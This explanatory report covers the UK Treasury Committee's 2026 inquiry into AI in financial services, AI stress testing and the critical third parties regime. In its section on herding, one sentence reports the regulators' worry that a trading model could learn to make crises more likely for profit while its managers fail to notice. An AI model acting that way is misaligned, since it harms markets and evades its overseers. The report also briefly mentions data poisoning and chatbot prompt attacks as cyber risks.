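# The Treasury Committee's 2026 report on AI and financial stability: AI stress tests and critical third parties

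## The authorities, their stress tests and the critical third parties regime before the report

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a committee of British MPs, reported in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) that the UK's financial authorities were not doing enough about the risks of AI. The committee made two requests that concern the stability of the whole financial system. It asked for stress tests specific to AI, and it asked the government to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would let the financial regulators oversee them.

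### Who does what

The Treasury Committee is a cross-party House of Commons committee that examines HM Treasury and its associated public bodies. It makes recommendations but cannot compel anyone to follow them. The government and the regulators reply to its reports, and the committee published the replies to this one from HM Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority on 16 April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

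HM Treasury, the finance ministry, decides which suppliers become critical third parties. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) carry out supervision. Inside the Bank, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the soundness of individual banks and insurers, while the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) monitors the financial system as a whole. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2024) describes the FPC's main task as "identifying, monitoring and taking action to remove or reduce systemic risks". The FPC can direct the regulators on some matters and make recommendations to them and to HM Treasury. The FCA is responsible for consumer protection, market integrity and competition.

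None of these bodies has written financial regulation specific to AI. A bank that uses an AI model to approve loans or make trades must follow the same rules as one that uses older software or people. These rules cover operational resilience (keeping important services going through a disruption), outsourcing and the responsibilities of senior managers. The authorities therefore had to use tests designed for other purposes to look for AI risks.

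### Testing a firm, a group of firms and a market

CBEST, which the regulators have run for more than a decade, is a simulated attack on one firm. Threat intelligence specialists first work out which attackers might plausibly target the firm's important services, and how. Penetration testers then imitate those attackers. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) explains that they do this on live production systems, so the exercise tests the firm's real configurations and security staff. It measures whether the firm can keep the testers out, detect them once they are in, and then contain them. In the 2024 round, some firms detected the testers but failed to contain them.

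The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises the following year's round of 13 assessments. The testers most often posed as state actors, organised criminals or malicious insiders, and a compromised supplier was among their most common ways in. They found unpatched systems, passwords stored in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did little to check callers' identities. The Bank also listed AI-driven automation among the techniques of highly capable attackers, so AI already featured in this kind of testing as a tool attackers might use. After the test, the firm plans its repairs and has to show that they reduce the risk.

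CBEST gives regulators a detailed picture of one institution but much less information about how an outage there would affect others. The Bank examines those effects through a cross-firm exercise, first called the Cyber Stress Test and later the Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST). In the 2022 scenario, an attacker redirected retail payments by altering payee details at two firms. The Bank of England's *Thematic findings 2022 cyber stress test* records that this was a desktop exercise and that the FPC chose to make it exploratory, with no pass or fail.

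The 2024 round moved to wholesale markets. *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test*, a letter to firms from two of the Bank's executive directors (Mackinnon and Benjamin, 2025), describes the voluntary exercise. The hypothetical attack corrupted the data used in settlement, when cash and securities change hands after a trade. Universal and specialist banks took part, and representatives of insurers and building societies played the customers of the disrupted service. They worked through three versions of the attack: a suspected one, a confirmed one and a longer one. Confirmation makes other firms more likely to cut their connections, and a longer outage makes some remedies unworkable.

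The participants were well prepared technically, with mature response and recovery plans, but less prepared for the consequences for the financial system. Some chose to process no transactions during the disruption, either because a partial service would make the records harder to reconcile afterwards or because they thought the FCA's rules on treating customers fairly forbade them to prioritise some payments over others. The FCA said, however, that a firm is more likely to break those rules if it rigidly processes payments in the order they arrived, whatever the wider damage.

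Funding was another weak point. Capital absorbs losses, but it does not make a stuck trade settle. A customer whose trade fails to settle lacks cash it was counting on and may have to sell other assets quickly to raise it. The banks providing the service could lend to such customers up to a limit, but they knew too little about their customers' funding to say whether they could keep lending through a long incident. Disconnection posed a harder dilemma, because a firm that disconnects from an infected system protects the rest of the sector but may also disable the manual workarounds that would keep the most important payments moving. Reconnecting takes time because firms want outside assurance that it is safe. Participants accepted that this could take longer than the FPC's tolerance for disruption to payments, under which firms should be able to complete a payment by the end of its intended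 day.

The Bank's broadest exercise, the system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES), examines how markets behave rather than cyber-attacks. The Bank launched the first SWES in June 2023 and published the results in November 2024, calling it the first exercise of its kind in the world. Around 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. They faced a hypothetical shock lasting ten business days, in which geopolitical tensions suddenly broke out, a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted, yields on UK government bonds (gilts) rose by 1.15 percentage points, and the extra yield that investors demand on sterling investment-grade corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points (Bank of England, 2024).

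In the first round, each firm reported what the shock would do to it and how it would respond. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the size of the whole market, and checked whether firms' expectations of one another matched. For the second round, it made the scenario worse to reflect the combined responses and asked the firms whether they would now act differently.

The first effect was a rush for cash and collateral. Firms other than banks faced about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for collateral from the other side of a loss-making position. They met most of these by pledging assets they already held, but ran into trouble when they then tried to rebuild their buffers. Many pension schemes invest through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which use borrowing to match the schemes' future payouts. These funds asked the schemes for an estimated £16.5 billion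 of new capital. The schemes raised much of it by selling assets or withdrawing from other funds, including funds that held corporate bonds, and those funds then had to sell assets as well. Banks were willing to take only about £4 billion of sterling investment-grade corporate bonds onto their own books, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. Sellers so outpaced buyers that prices had to fall fast for trade to continue at all, which the Bank called a "jump to illiquidity".

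Testing any single pension scheme would not have revealed this. Each scheme's plan to sell corporate bonds in an emergency is sensible if the market is working, and a tester who examined that scheme alone would probably have accepted that assumption. The plan fails only when many schemes follow similar plans in the same week. The same problem arose with repo, a form of short-term borrowing against securities. Many non-bank firms counted on borrowing more this way in a crisis, but most banks, acting prudently from their own standpoint, intended to lend no more. Across the sample, banks would have increased financing for fewer than a fifth of the client entities. In the speech *The SWES*, Foulger (2024), a Bank official, drew the general lesson that behaviour which is rational for each firm can combine into a risk for all of them.

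That lesson makes the SWES relevant to AI, since firms that rely on similar models might also react alike, but the exercise did not test for this. Its results rest on what firms said they would do, starting from their balance sheets on 31 October 2023, and the Bank had to simplify markets in which some assets trade at extremely high frequencies. What a firm says it would do is decent evidence about a pension scheme with a written list of assets to sell, but probably worse evidence about an automated system facing conditions that nobody at the firm has seen.

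### Bringing suppliers under oversight

All of these exercises work mainly through financial firms, but some of the most likely points of failure are other companies that many of those firms use at once. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience in a macroprudential framework* cites a February 2023 cyber-attack on ION, a supplier of clearing services for derivatives, and a July 2024 outage at Swift, the global messaging service, that affected wholesale payments in the UK and other countries.

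The FPC had been following this danger since 2017, and cloud providers in particular since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that growing reliance on a few such companies could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators gained more direct oversight of their resilience. HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) traces the critical third parties (CTP) regime to that conclusion. The government announced its plans in 2022, and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 turned them into law by adding a chapter to the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*.

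Under section 312L of that Act, HM Treasury may designate a supplier only if, in its opinion, failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could destabilise the financial system or undermine confidence in it. It must first consider how material the services are to activities essential to the economy or the financial system, and how many and what types of firms use them. HM Treasury has considerable discretion, because it needs only an opinion about what could happen and can count several services together even if none would qualify alone. The test does not mention cloud computing or AI, so an AI company qualifies on the same terms as any other supplier.

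A designation usually begins when the regulators send HM Treasury a recommendation. If HM Treasury sees merit in it, it writes to the company and normally allows three months for formal representations. It must also consult the regulators. It then expects to decide within about another three months, so the process should take about six months from recommendation to decision. HM Treasury designates the company through regulations that neither House of Parliament debates or approves. It can also start the process without a recommendation, so a delay by the regulators does not legally prevent ministers from acting.

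The duties that follow designation come mostly from the regulators' own rules, which the Bank, the PRA and the FCA published together in November 2024 and which took effect on 1 January 2025. At the top stand six Fundamental Rules, set out in the FCA's *CTPS 3.2 The CTP Fundamental Rules*. A critical third party must:

1. conduct its business with integrity;
2. conduct its business with due skill, care and diligence;
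3. act prudently;
4. have effective risk strategies and risk management systems;
5. organise and control its affairs responsibly and effectively;
6. deal openly and co-operatively with the regulators, and disclose to them what they would reasonably expect to know.

The regime also imposes more concrete obligations, and the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) explains how the regulators settled them after consultation. A designated company must set a maximum tolerable level of disruption for each important service, test whether it could keep the service running in severe but plausible scenarios, and rehearse its plans for managing incidents. It must give the regulators a self-assessment within three months of designation and then one every year, with the annual ones also going to the firms that use its important services. It must also file initial, intermediate and final reports on each reportable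 incident. The Bank of England's rule instrument defines such incidents to include any event, or linked series of events, that seriously disrupts a systemic service.

When HM Treasury designates a company as a critical third party, the first five Fundamental Rules and the main resilience requirements cover only its "systemic third party services", meaning those whose failure could threaten stability or confidence. Only the sixth rule covers everything the company provides to financial firms. If HM Treasury designates a cloud company because banks run their core systems on its servers, an AI model that the company also sells to those banks comes under the full rules only if it is itself systemic or could affect the resilience of a service that is. One consultation respondent warned that so narrow a scope might not guard against future threats, and proposed graded duties for all services. The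 regulators rejected this as too complicated to oversee, though A&O Shearman's *UK Regulators Finalize Rules on Critical Third Parties* notes that they will keep the narrower scope of the first five rules under review.

The Act lets the regulators demand information from a designated company, commission reports on it from outside experts, open investigations, and direct it to do something or to stop doing it. If the company breaks the rules, they can censure it publicly, attach conditions to its services, or bar it from serving financial firms. The chapter does not list fines among its disciplinary measures. The regulators may impose a ban only if they are satisfied that it will not threaten financial stability or confidence, a condition that becomes harder to meet the more the system depends on the company. For the largest suppliers, the power to give directions is therefore likely to matter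 more than the threat of a ban.

Banks and insurers remain responsible for the suppliers they choose, even when a supplier has been designated under the critical third parties (CTP) regime. Designation means that a company's failure would be dangerous, and the regulators told firms that it does not certify the company as safer than its competitors. Customers also have to plan for outages themselves, because a supplier may not know how each customer has configured its service or which of the customer's own services depend on it. The CTP regime covers what a single bank cannot do, which is to see how many of its rivals rely on the same supplier and to make that supplier invest for the sake of the whole system.

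It could do so only once a company's designation took effect, because that is when the duties begin. When the Treasury Committee reported, the rules had been in force for a year, but no company had been designated. The first designations came in July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reported.

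## The inquiry of 2025 and the report of January 2026

The Treasury Committee opened its inquiry into AI in financial services on 3 February 2025, a month after the rules for critical third parties took effect. It received 84 written submissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). TheCityUK, an industry body, welcomed the government's approach to regulation but listed market concentration, dependence on outside suppliers and AI-enhanced cyber threats among the risks to manage.

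The Treasury Committee held four hearings. Its *Oral evidence* (2025) of 7 May records the first, with trade associations for banks, insurers and wholesale market firms. Jana Mackintosh of UK Finance, the banking association, argued there that many of the risks were not new, though AI could amplify them. The Bank of England and the FCA appeared on 15 October. Lucy Rigby, the Economic Secretary to the Treasury and minister responsible for financial services, appeared on 4 November.

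On 17 September the Treasury Committee had also written to six technology companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS, Amazon's cloud business), Anthropic, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It asked all six how they prepared for outages and how designation as a critical third party would affect them. It also asked all except Amazon, which received a shorter list of questions, what they had done about the risk that AI-driven trading could cause volatility and contagion. Amazon still discussed trading in its reply. It expected AI agents (systems that take actions towards a goal with limited human direction) to connect to financial firms' existing systems and improve their quantitative trading, according to Radmore's *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee*.

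The committee published the companies' replies on 9 October 2025 and its own report on 20 January 2026, under the reference HC 684.

### Cyberattacks, suppliers and herding

The committee identified three risks to financial stability and gave each a single sentence. AI could bring more and larger cyberattacks, financial firms rely on a few American technology companies, and AI-driven trading could lead to herding. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), which the Financial Policy Committee (FPC) published in April 2025, is the best source for the reasoning behind those sentences.

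AI helps cyber-attackers carry out familiar attacks faster and on a larger scale, for example by writing phishing messages tailored to each victim or faking a colleague's voice. Firms' own AI systems also give attackers new targets. An attacker might corrupt the data used to train a model, or give a customer-facing chatbot instructions that make it reveal confidential information. Most such attacks would hurt one firm, but the FPC worried that many important firms might use the same model with the same weakness, in which case one method of attack would work against all of them.

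The evidence for this risk was mostly expert judgement. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, told the MPs that AI increased the speed, volume and sophistication of attacks, and that deepfakes were already in use, but she described the changes in cybersecurity technology as incremental. Firms that answered a 2024 survey by the Bank and the FCA put cybersecurity near the top of their AI risks and expected the risk to grow, but they also expected AI to become much more useful for defence. The FPC called the overall effect uncertain. It cited ransomware attacks on financial firms and their suppliers to show how disruption can spread, but acknowledged that none had affected financial stability.

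Banks' dependence on a few suppliers is easier to document. The most powerful models cost so much to develop that banks generally buy access to them. A bank that builds its own model may still rent computing power from a cloud company and buy training data from another business. If customer services at many banks came to depend on one supplier's model, an outage at that supplier could stop all of them from making urgent payments. The FPC's precedent was the worldwide IT failure of July 2024, caused by a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

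The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) of 15 October records that Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, gave the MPs figures from the Bank's and FCA's surveys. The top three suppliers accounted for almost 75% of cloud services, 45% of models and about 30% of data. The figure for models had almost doubled since the 2022 survey. Among the MPs, John Glen put the three big American cloud companies at 60% to 65% of the cloud market, and Bobby Dean cited a statistic that 90% of UK banks rely on AI from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These figures measure different things, but all indicate heavy concentration.

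None of these market shares shows how well a bank would cope if its supplier failed. The danger is greatest when firms cannot switch quickly. Rusu said that a sensible technology chief spreads services across several providers and knows which one will take over. David Geale of the FCA gave the closest thing to a record of actual harm when he said that third parties had caused around 38% of recent outages, though the figure was not specific to AI.

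Dean was also uneasy that the suppliers were American, given how unpredictable US politics had become. Tom Mutton, a director at the Bank, replied that a supplier's importance to the UK mattered more than its location. He also told the committee that suppliers tend to provide AI models, cloud computing and data together, which makes it hard to oversee one without the others.

Herding means that many market participants make the same trades at the same time, which enlarges price moves. AI could make herding more likely if firms buy the same few models, train their own on the same data, or separately settle on similar designs. If they have also borrowed to buy the same assets, a fall in prices may force them to sell at once, pushing prices down further. The FPC also raised the possibility that a model could learn that it makes more money in a crisis and act to make one more likely, without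 its human managers noticing.

Hall told the MPs that AI trading could become dangerous by working very well. If one kind of model values assets more accurately than the rest, it gains market share, and the traders who do not use it lose money and drop out. The market becomes more efficient but also more uniform, which makes it more brittle when something unexpected happens. Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, the American hedge fund that failed in 1998. In Hall's account, the fund's model was still correct, but the fund had taken such large positions that it could not survive a period when prices moved away from fair value.

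An example with invented numbers shows how uniformity can make a mass sell-off more likely. Suppose that 100 funds each have a 10% chance of selling £1 billion of bonds on a bad day. Expected sales are £10 billion, whether the funds decide independently or all follow one model. If they decide independently, the total stays fairly close to £10 billion, and the chance that it reaches £20 billion or more is about 0.2%. If they all follow one model, there is a 10% chance that every fund sells, for a total of £100 billion, and a 90% chance that none do.

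A supervisor who examined any one of these funds would find the same 10% chance in both cases. Average sales would also be the same, and most of the time the uniform market would look calmer than the diverse one. A little diversity would not remove the danger. If ten independent models each guided ten funds, the chance of sales of £20 billion or more would rise from 10% with a single model to about 26%, because two of the ten models would be enough to cause them. But the chance of sales of £50 billion or more would fall from 10% to about 0.16%.

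In 2025, real markets appeared to be much closer to the first case. The FPC found that trading firms and hedge funds tended to build their models in-house, mostly kept a human involved, and had not found one technique that generally beat the others. Models that trade on their own did not appear to be widely used. They need a lot of high-quality data, which many markets lack, and they can behave unexpectedly in conditions unlike those they were trained on. In the 2024 survey, firms described only 2% of all their AI uses as fully autonomous.

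The FPC cited work by the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which found that more than half of the patents filed by high-frequency and algorithmic trading firms now related to AI. People in the field told the IMF that their main fears about generative AI in capital markets were herding and market concentration. Of the three risks, herding had the clearest mechanism and the least evidence that it was already happening. The FPC noted that AI might even reduce herding by improving firms' risk management or by letting investment managers offer clients more varied portfolios.

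### The regulators' defence

The Bank and the FCA accepted that these risks existed, but thought they could handle them with their existing rules. Geale argued that the senior managers regime makes a named person accountable for what a firm does, including with AI, and that "I did not understand it" is no defence. The FCA had already taken enforcement action against a firm in the high-cost, short-term credit market that did not adequately understand its own algorithm. Rusu argued that rules written for particular technologies go out of date. For example, other jurisdictions had classed credit decisions as a high-risk use of AI, but the FCA had since seen many cases in which AI gave borrowers a better outcome.

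They also thought they had time. Firms told the Bank and the FCA that roughly 70% of their uses of AI were of low importance, such as identity checks on customers. Hall said that the FPC did not see a systemic risk in the AI that firms had adopted so far, so it had recommended no new powers. Rigby, the minister, took the same view at the November hearing. When the MP John Grady described the regulators' approach as monitoring AI for now and stepping in if something went wrong, she agreed with the description and said that the existing framework was the right one.

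This defence is reasonable for a chatbot or a lending model, where the firm that makes the mistake can find and fix it, but it has weaknesses even there. Mutton told the MPs that only 34% of firms' managements felt they fully understood the models they used, and Geale knew of no case in which the FCA had told a firm that its management structures were inadequate for AI.

It is much less convincing for herding. Even if all 100 fund managers in the illustration above could explain their model, show they had tested it and meet every duty the FCA placed on them, the market would still be fragile. No senior manager is responsible for how closely a firm's trades resemble its competitors'. The FPC's April paper made the same general point, and Hall conceded that diversity across a whole market is "quite hard for us to monitor".

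A stress test of the whole market is one way to look for this kind of fragility. At the October hearing, Grady asked whether the authorities had made contingency plans for a market crash driven by AI. Hall said that the system-wide exploratory scenario the Bank completed in 2024 had not been about AI, but suggested that the Bank could use an AI-driven scenario in a similar exercise in future, which "could be pretty valuable".

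Claims Journal (2026) reported that Hall had told the MPs an AI-specific market stress test would be valuable. In the transcript, however, his offer depended on the risks evolving and on the Bank being able to think of a scenario. In April, the FPC had likewise listed system-wide exercises on AI, and operational stress tests built around AI-enabled threats, as things it might do later if the risks developed. The committee and the FPC largely agreed that such tests could be useful, but differed over whether to wait for the risks to grow first.

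### The Amazon outage and the missing designations

On 20 October 2025, five days after the October hearing, a fault at Amazon Web Services disrupted more than 1,000 companies around the world. *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage* (Gerace, 2025) reported that they included Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland. Financial Institutions News also named the London Stock Exchange Group's data services and the website of HMRC, the tax authority, and traced the fault to Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia. Microsoft's cloud also failed the following week, and PublicTechnology named NatWest among the organisations reportedly affected.

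A government minister told the House of Lords that Amazon blamed its outage on the configuration of its domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use to find each other, and that there was no evidence of malicious activity (Parallel Parliament, *Amazon Web Services Debate*, 2025). The outage was therefore good evidence that a fault at one American supplier could reach several British financial institutions at once, but it did not show that such a fault could destabilise the financial system. No AI system caused the outage, and its main relevance to AI is that many AI services run on the same clouds.

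The AWS outage made the government's delay in designating critical third parties harder to explain. The committee's chair, Dame Meg Hillier, wrote to Rigby the same day. Computer Weekly (2025) reported that she asked why HM Treasury had not designated Amazon, although it had been able to since January. According to w.media's *AWS outage raises concerns in UK*, she also asked whether HM Treasury was worried that "seemingly key parts of our IT infrastructure are hosted abroad". Rigby replied on 29 October and confirmed that HM Treasury had not yet designated any company.

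Amazon and Google had both told the committee in their October replies that they expected to be designated, and Google said it was already prepared, so the suppliers were not delaying designation. Radmore noted that the biggest providers supported the regime but cautioned against duplicating the oversight they already faced. Some smaller companies, and some that did not focus on finance, did not expect to be designated.

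At the hearing on 4 November, recorded in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), Dean pointed out that the cloud companies' market shares were public and asked whether Rigby was happy that the list of critical third parties was still empty. Rigby answered that the authorities already monitored operational incidents carefully, but accepted that the government had created the regime because "something more is needed".

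James Fairburn, a Treasury official, described the usual six-month process but would not say whether the regulators had sent any recommendations. Dame Harriett Baldwin asked whether HM Treasury had to wait for a recommendation, and Fairburn said it did. Later in the hearing, Hillier told the witnesses that nothing in the Act stopped HM Treasury from starting a designation, and that it could have started one for Amazon after the outage. "We should check," Fairburn replied. Hillier wrote again that day to follow up. The Treasury Committee's *AI in financial services* (2025) page lists Rigby's answer under 13 November.

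The exchange bears on whether ministers or the regulators were responsible for the delay that left the list empty. HM Treasury did not have to wait for the regulators, so ministers had chosen to wait. Fairburn gave a sensible reason for this choice, that the regulators know much more about which services the financial system depends on. But this explains the delay less well for Amazon, whose importance nobody at the hearing disputed.

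When Baldwin asked whether HM Treasury would have designated any companies by the same time next year, Rigby replied, "yes, I suspect that there will be."

### What the committee recommended

The committee concluded in its report that the authorities were taking a "wait-and-see approach" and were not doing enough to manage the risks of AI, a description the Bank later rejected. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI* (2026), the committee noted that more than 75% of UK financial services firms were using AI. Vixio's *Lawmakers Warn UK's AI Oversight in Financial Services is Too Passive* reports that the committee also criticised the lack of AI-specific cyber and market stress testing.

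Paragraphs 21 to 24 of the report contain the committee's proposals on financial stability. The committee recommended that the Bank of England and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to better prepare firms for an AI-driven market shock, and that HM Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. It also set out a monitoring role for the FPC.

The recommendation on stress tests has no deadline. The committee did not say whether it wanted another system-wide scenario, a cross-firm operational test or something new, or which firms should take part. It had criticised the absence of both cyber and market tests, but the recommendation covers only market shocks, so the Bank could satisfy its wording without testing for an AI-enabled cyberattack or the failure of an AI supplier.

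"AI-driven" is also ambiguous. It could mean a crash that AI traders make worse, which Grady asked Hall about, or a collapse in the share prices of AI companies. At the same hearing, Hall called high valuations the imminent risk and described the dangers of AI use as long-term and hypothetical. To test for herding by AI traders, the Bank would need to know how firms' models react to falling prices and to each other, whereas to test for a fall in AI shares it would mainly need to know who owns them and who has lent to their owners.

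The recommendation on designation is firmer, because anyone can check at the end of 2026 whether HM Treasury has met it. But the committee asked for little on timing that the minister, Rigby, had not already predicted. Rigby's forecast ran to early November 2026, almost two months before the committee's deadline, and a six-month designation process could start as late as June and still finish in time. The committee did ask for broader designation, since it wanted all of the major providers designated and Rigby had expected some designations.

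The report did not define a major AI provider. The six companies that received letters might serve as a rough guide, though one of them, Meta, had replied that it had no specific strategy for financial services. The legal test for designation does not mention AI, so it does not clarify the term. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell both AI models and cloud computing, so HM Treasury could designate them for their cloud services and claim to have covered the major AI providers too. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which banks know for its models, might be "major" by any ordinary standard and still fall outside the regime.

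In *Financial services are not prepared for AI risks*, Hillier wrote that the government already had the powers to protect the public better against outages but was "dragging its feet". She was less blunt about what it should do instead.

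## Stress tests for AI after the report, January to December 2026

The phrase "AI stress test" covers at least three kinds of exercise. An operational test might examine how banks would keep payments moving if attackers used AI to break into several of them at once, or if a supplier of AI or cloud services failed. A valuation test would examine the effects of investors losing confidence in AI companies, whose shares and bonds then fall, which could hurt even a bank that used no AI. A trading test would examine a market shock that AI trading systems cause or make worse.

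A good result in one of these tests does little to predict the results of the others. For example, a bank that can restore its systems overnight may still have lent heavily to hedge funds that own chipmakers' shares. By early December 2026, the Bank of England had modelled a fall in AI share prices and planned an operational test involving frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) for 2027. It had not decided whether to hold a trading test, the exercise most relevant to the Treasury Committee's worry about herding.

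### The dispute over "wait and see"

Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied to the committee in a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She denied that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She pointed to a 2022 discussion paper on how existing rules apply to AI, the Bank's 2023 principles on model risk for banks, and a consortium of public bodies and firms that was studying, among other things, how AI might speed up contagion in markets. She added that the industry had welcomed the Prudential Regulation Authority's approach. That is some evidence that the rules are workable, but firms are not neutral judges of whether the rules are strict enough, because they would bear the cost of stricter ones.

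Breeden agreed with the committee that stress tests were a valuable way to study AI. She said the Bank was analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and core financial markets, so that its wider stress testing would cover a broad range of outcomes. It was also working to add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests, and developing simulations with foreign counterparts to learn when AI trading agents would herd. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) described this work as testing already under way, but Breeden did not name any AI-specific stress test that the Bank had completed with firms.

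She justified the pace by citing the FPC's finding, published in April, that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that would present systemic risk. The FPC also expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked the Bank and the FCA to do further work on agents in payments and financial markets.

Breeden was right to reject "wait and see" if the phrase means doing nothing, but it fits her letter fairly well if it means studying a risk and holding back stronger measures until the risk is visible. She promised to monitor adoption closely and to act "when justified". The Bank had a practical reason to hold back, because a system-wide exercise depends on firms' accounts of how they would react, and a firm with no trading agents has nothing to report about them. But these exercises are slow. The first, the SWES that ended in 2024, took about 17 months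 from launch to results, so if the Bank starts only once adoption has taken off, it may get the results well after it needs them.

The same month, Anthropic's new model, Mythos, proved far better than its predecessors at finding weaknesses in software. Hillier, the committee's chair, cited it when she replied that a proactive approach to AI risk had never been more important, according to the news site Claw Times, which took her words from the trade outlet PYMNTS.

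Some of the Bank's language then changed. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal on 29 June, Breeden (2026) said "we were surprised this Spring" and urged her audience to expect more surprises. She noted that the length of software task AI could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four months in 2024, and might now be growing even faster.

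On 14 July, the MP Bobby Dean reminded Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, that regulators had told the inquiry their existing frameworks were fine, and asked whether he still thought so. Bailey did not answer directly. He told the Treasury Committee that the people running Anthropic and OpenAI had been surprised too. He also distinguished the cyber threat from the risks of banks' own use of AI, and called the committee's report "very helpful and very good" on those risks.

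Mythos strengthened the committee's general case that AI could outrun the regulators' timetable. It did much less for the specific recommendation on market shocks.

### A fall in the value of AI companies

The Bank of England has gone furthest with AI companies' valuations. In July, it published a scenario in which investors in the US reassess how productive and profitable AI will be, and the share prices of AI companies fall sharply. AI companies made up around half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. The index made up around half the value of the world's stock markets, so AI companies accounted for roughly a quarter of that value. British indices contain far fewer AI companies, but the Bank still expected a crash to affect the UK, mainly by making it harder and more expensive to raise money.

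Bailey told the MPs in July that the Bank had run a stress exercise on "just this question" and that the shock reduced UK growth. He added that interest rates might adjust in response, so the effect on growth would depend partly on what policymakers did.

Borrowing could make such a fall much worse. According to the July report, hedge funds' borrowing from the banks that finance their share trades rose by around 40% in a year. The report also drew attention to leveraged exchange-traded funds, which promise investors a multiple of the market's daily return. Suppose a fund has $100 million of investors' money and promises twice the daily return on AI shares, so it holds $200 million of them. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund loses $20 million, leaving it with $80 million of investors' money and $180 million of shares. It must then sell $20 million of shares to restore the two-to-one ratio,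 and every similar fund has to sell shares on the same day for the same reason.

These funds were still small, at around $200 billion in the US compared with $15 trillion in ordinary share funds. But because a simple formula makes them sell together, a valuation test can capture a kind of herding without any AI trader in the scenario.

AI companies have also borrowed much more themselves, which extends the losses from shareholders to lenders. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimated by November that the large technology firms building AI data centres would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount. That was about 8% of all bonds issued by companies with investment-grade credit ratings. The Bank warned the same month that the financing had become "increasingly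 complex, circular and opaque", which made trouble in one part of the system more likely to spread.

The July scenario was the Bank's own analysis. It can give the FPC a rough estimate of the possible damage, but it does not require a pension scheme or a hedge fund to work out what it would sell. In the first SWES, firms' own answers revealed the conflicting plans.

A second SWES, now under way, does question firms and covers private markets, where companies raise money outside public stock and bond markets. Nathanaël Benjamin, a Bank executive director, told the July hearing that all the major players were taking part voluntarily and had already given the Bank data on their exposures that it had never had before. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report of 21 October, described the scenario as a global supply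 and geopolitical shock that causes a deep recession, with AI valuations falling and AI development slowing.

The exercise was then near the end of its first round and was due to conclude in 2027. It should show how private lenders and investors would respond to a recession that includes an AI slump. Because the scenario combines the AI slump with other shocks, the results may not show how much of the damage the slump would cause alone.

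### Mythos and the operational tests

Mythos alarmed the authorities because old software contains flaws that people have overlooked for years. A model that finds these flaws quickly helps both banks repairing their systems and criminals trying to break in. In May, the Bank, the FCA and HM Treasury told firms to speed up their repairs, manage the risks from suppliers and adopt automated defences, as RegAlert's *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models* (2026) summarised.

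Benjamin told the MPs that defenders typically get access to new models before attackers do, which gives them time to prepare. Bailey added that an attacker could not just obtain Mythos and run it independently. But he said that each model was overtaken within two or three months, and that developers expected openly available versions to follow, which would make access much harder to restrict.

When a bank has to update its software more often and with less time for checks, it is more likely to cause an outage itself, as CrowdStrike did in 2024. An operational test that included only attackers would miss this risk. The test would also need to make participants choose between leaving a known security flaw unfixed and installing an update that might stop payments.

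The Bank launched a Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum in July, bringing together the regulators, HM Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and financial firms with access to advanced models. According to UK Finance, the Bank was also considering AI scenarios for its CBEST test attacks on individual firms and for a related scheme called STAR-FS. It wanted to emphasise disruption at several firms at once and shorter times to respond. These changes would matter because a bank's recovery plan may assume that it has days to investigate, or that its competitors are working normally and can take over some of its payments.

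The Bank of England already had a cross-firm test running, but it was about suppliers rather than AI. According to its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page, the Bank launched the 2026 exercise in April, with a scenario in which a cloud provider and other outside suppliers suffer disruption. It aligned this scenario with SIMEX26, an industry simulation. In October, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a body of firms and authorities, simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, in what was almost certainly SIMEX26.

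The cloud scenario resembles the Amazon outage of October 2025. It might not show what happens when a model keeps running but produces bad answers, or when a supplier withdraws a model for security reasons. The Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027.

The 2027 CORST will be the first cross-firm test to include frontier AI. The Bank announced it in the Financial Stability Report of 26 November, and Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) set out the plan. The test will examine how an AI-related disruption could affect financial stability, and how firms and the wider sector would respond and restore their services. The Bank is also updating CBEST to reflect what attackers can now do. The financial authorities planned an exercise for December to practise coordinating their response to several frontier AI incidents at once.

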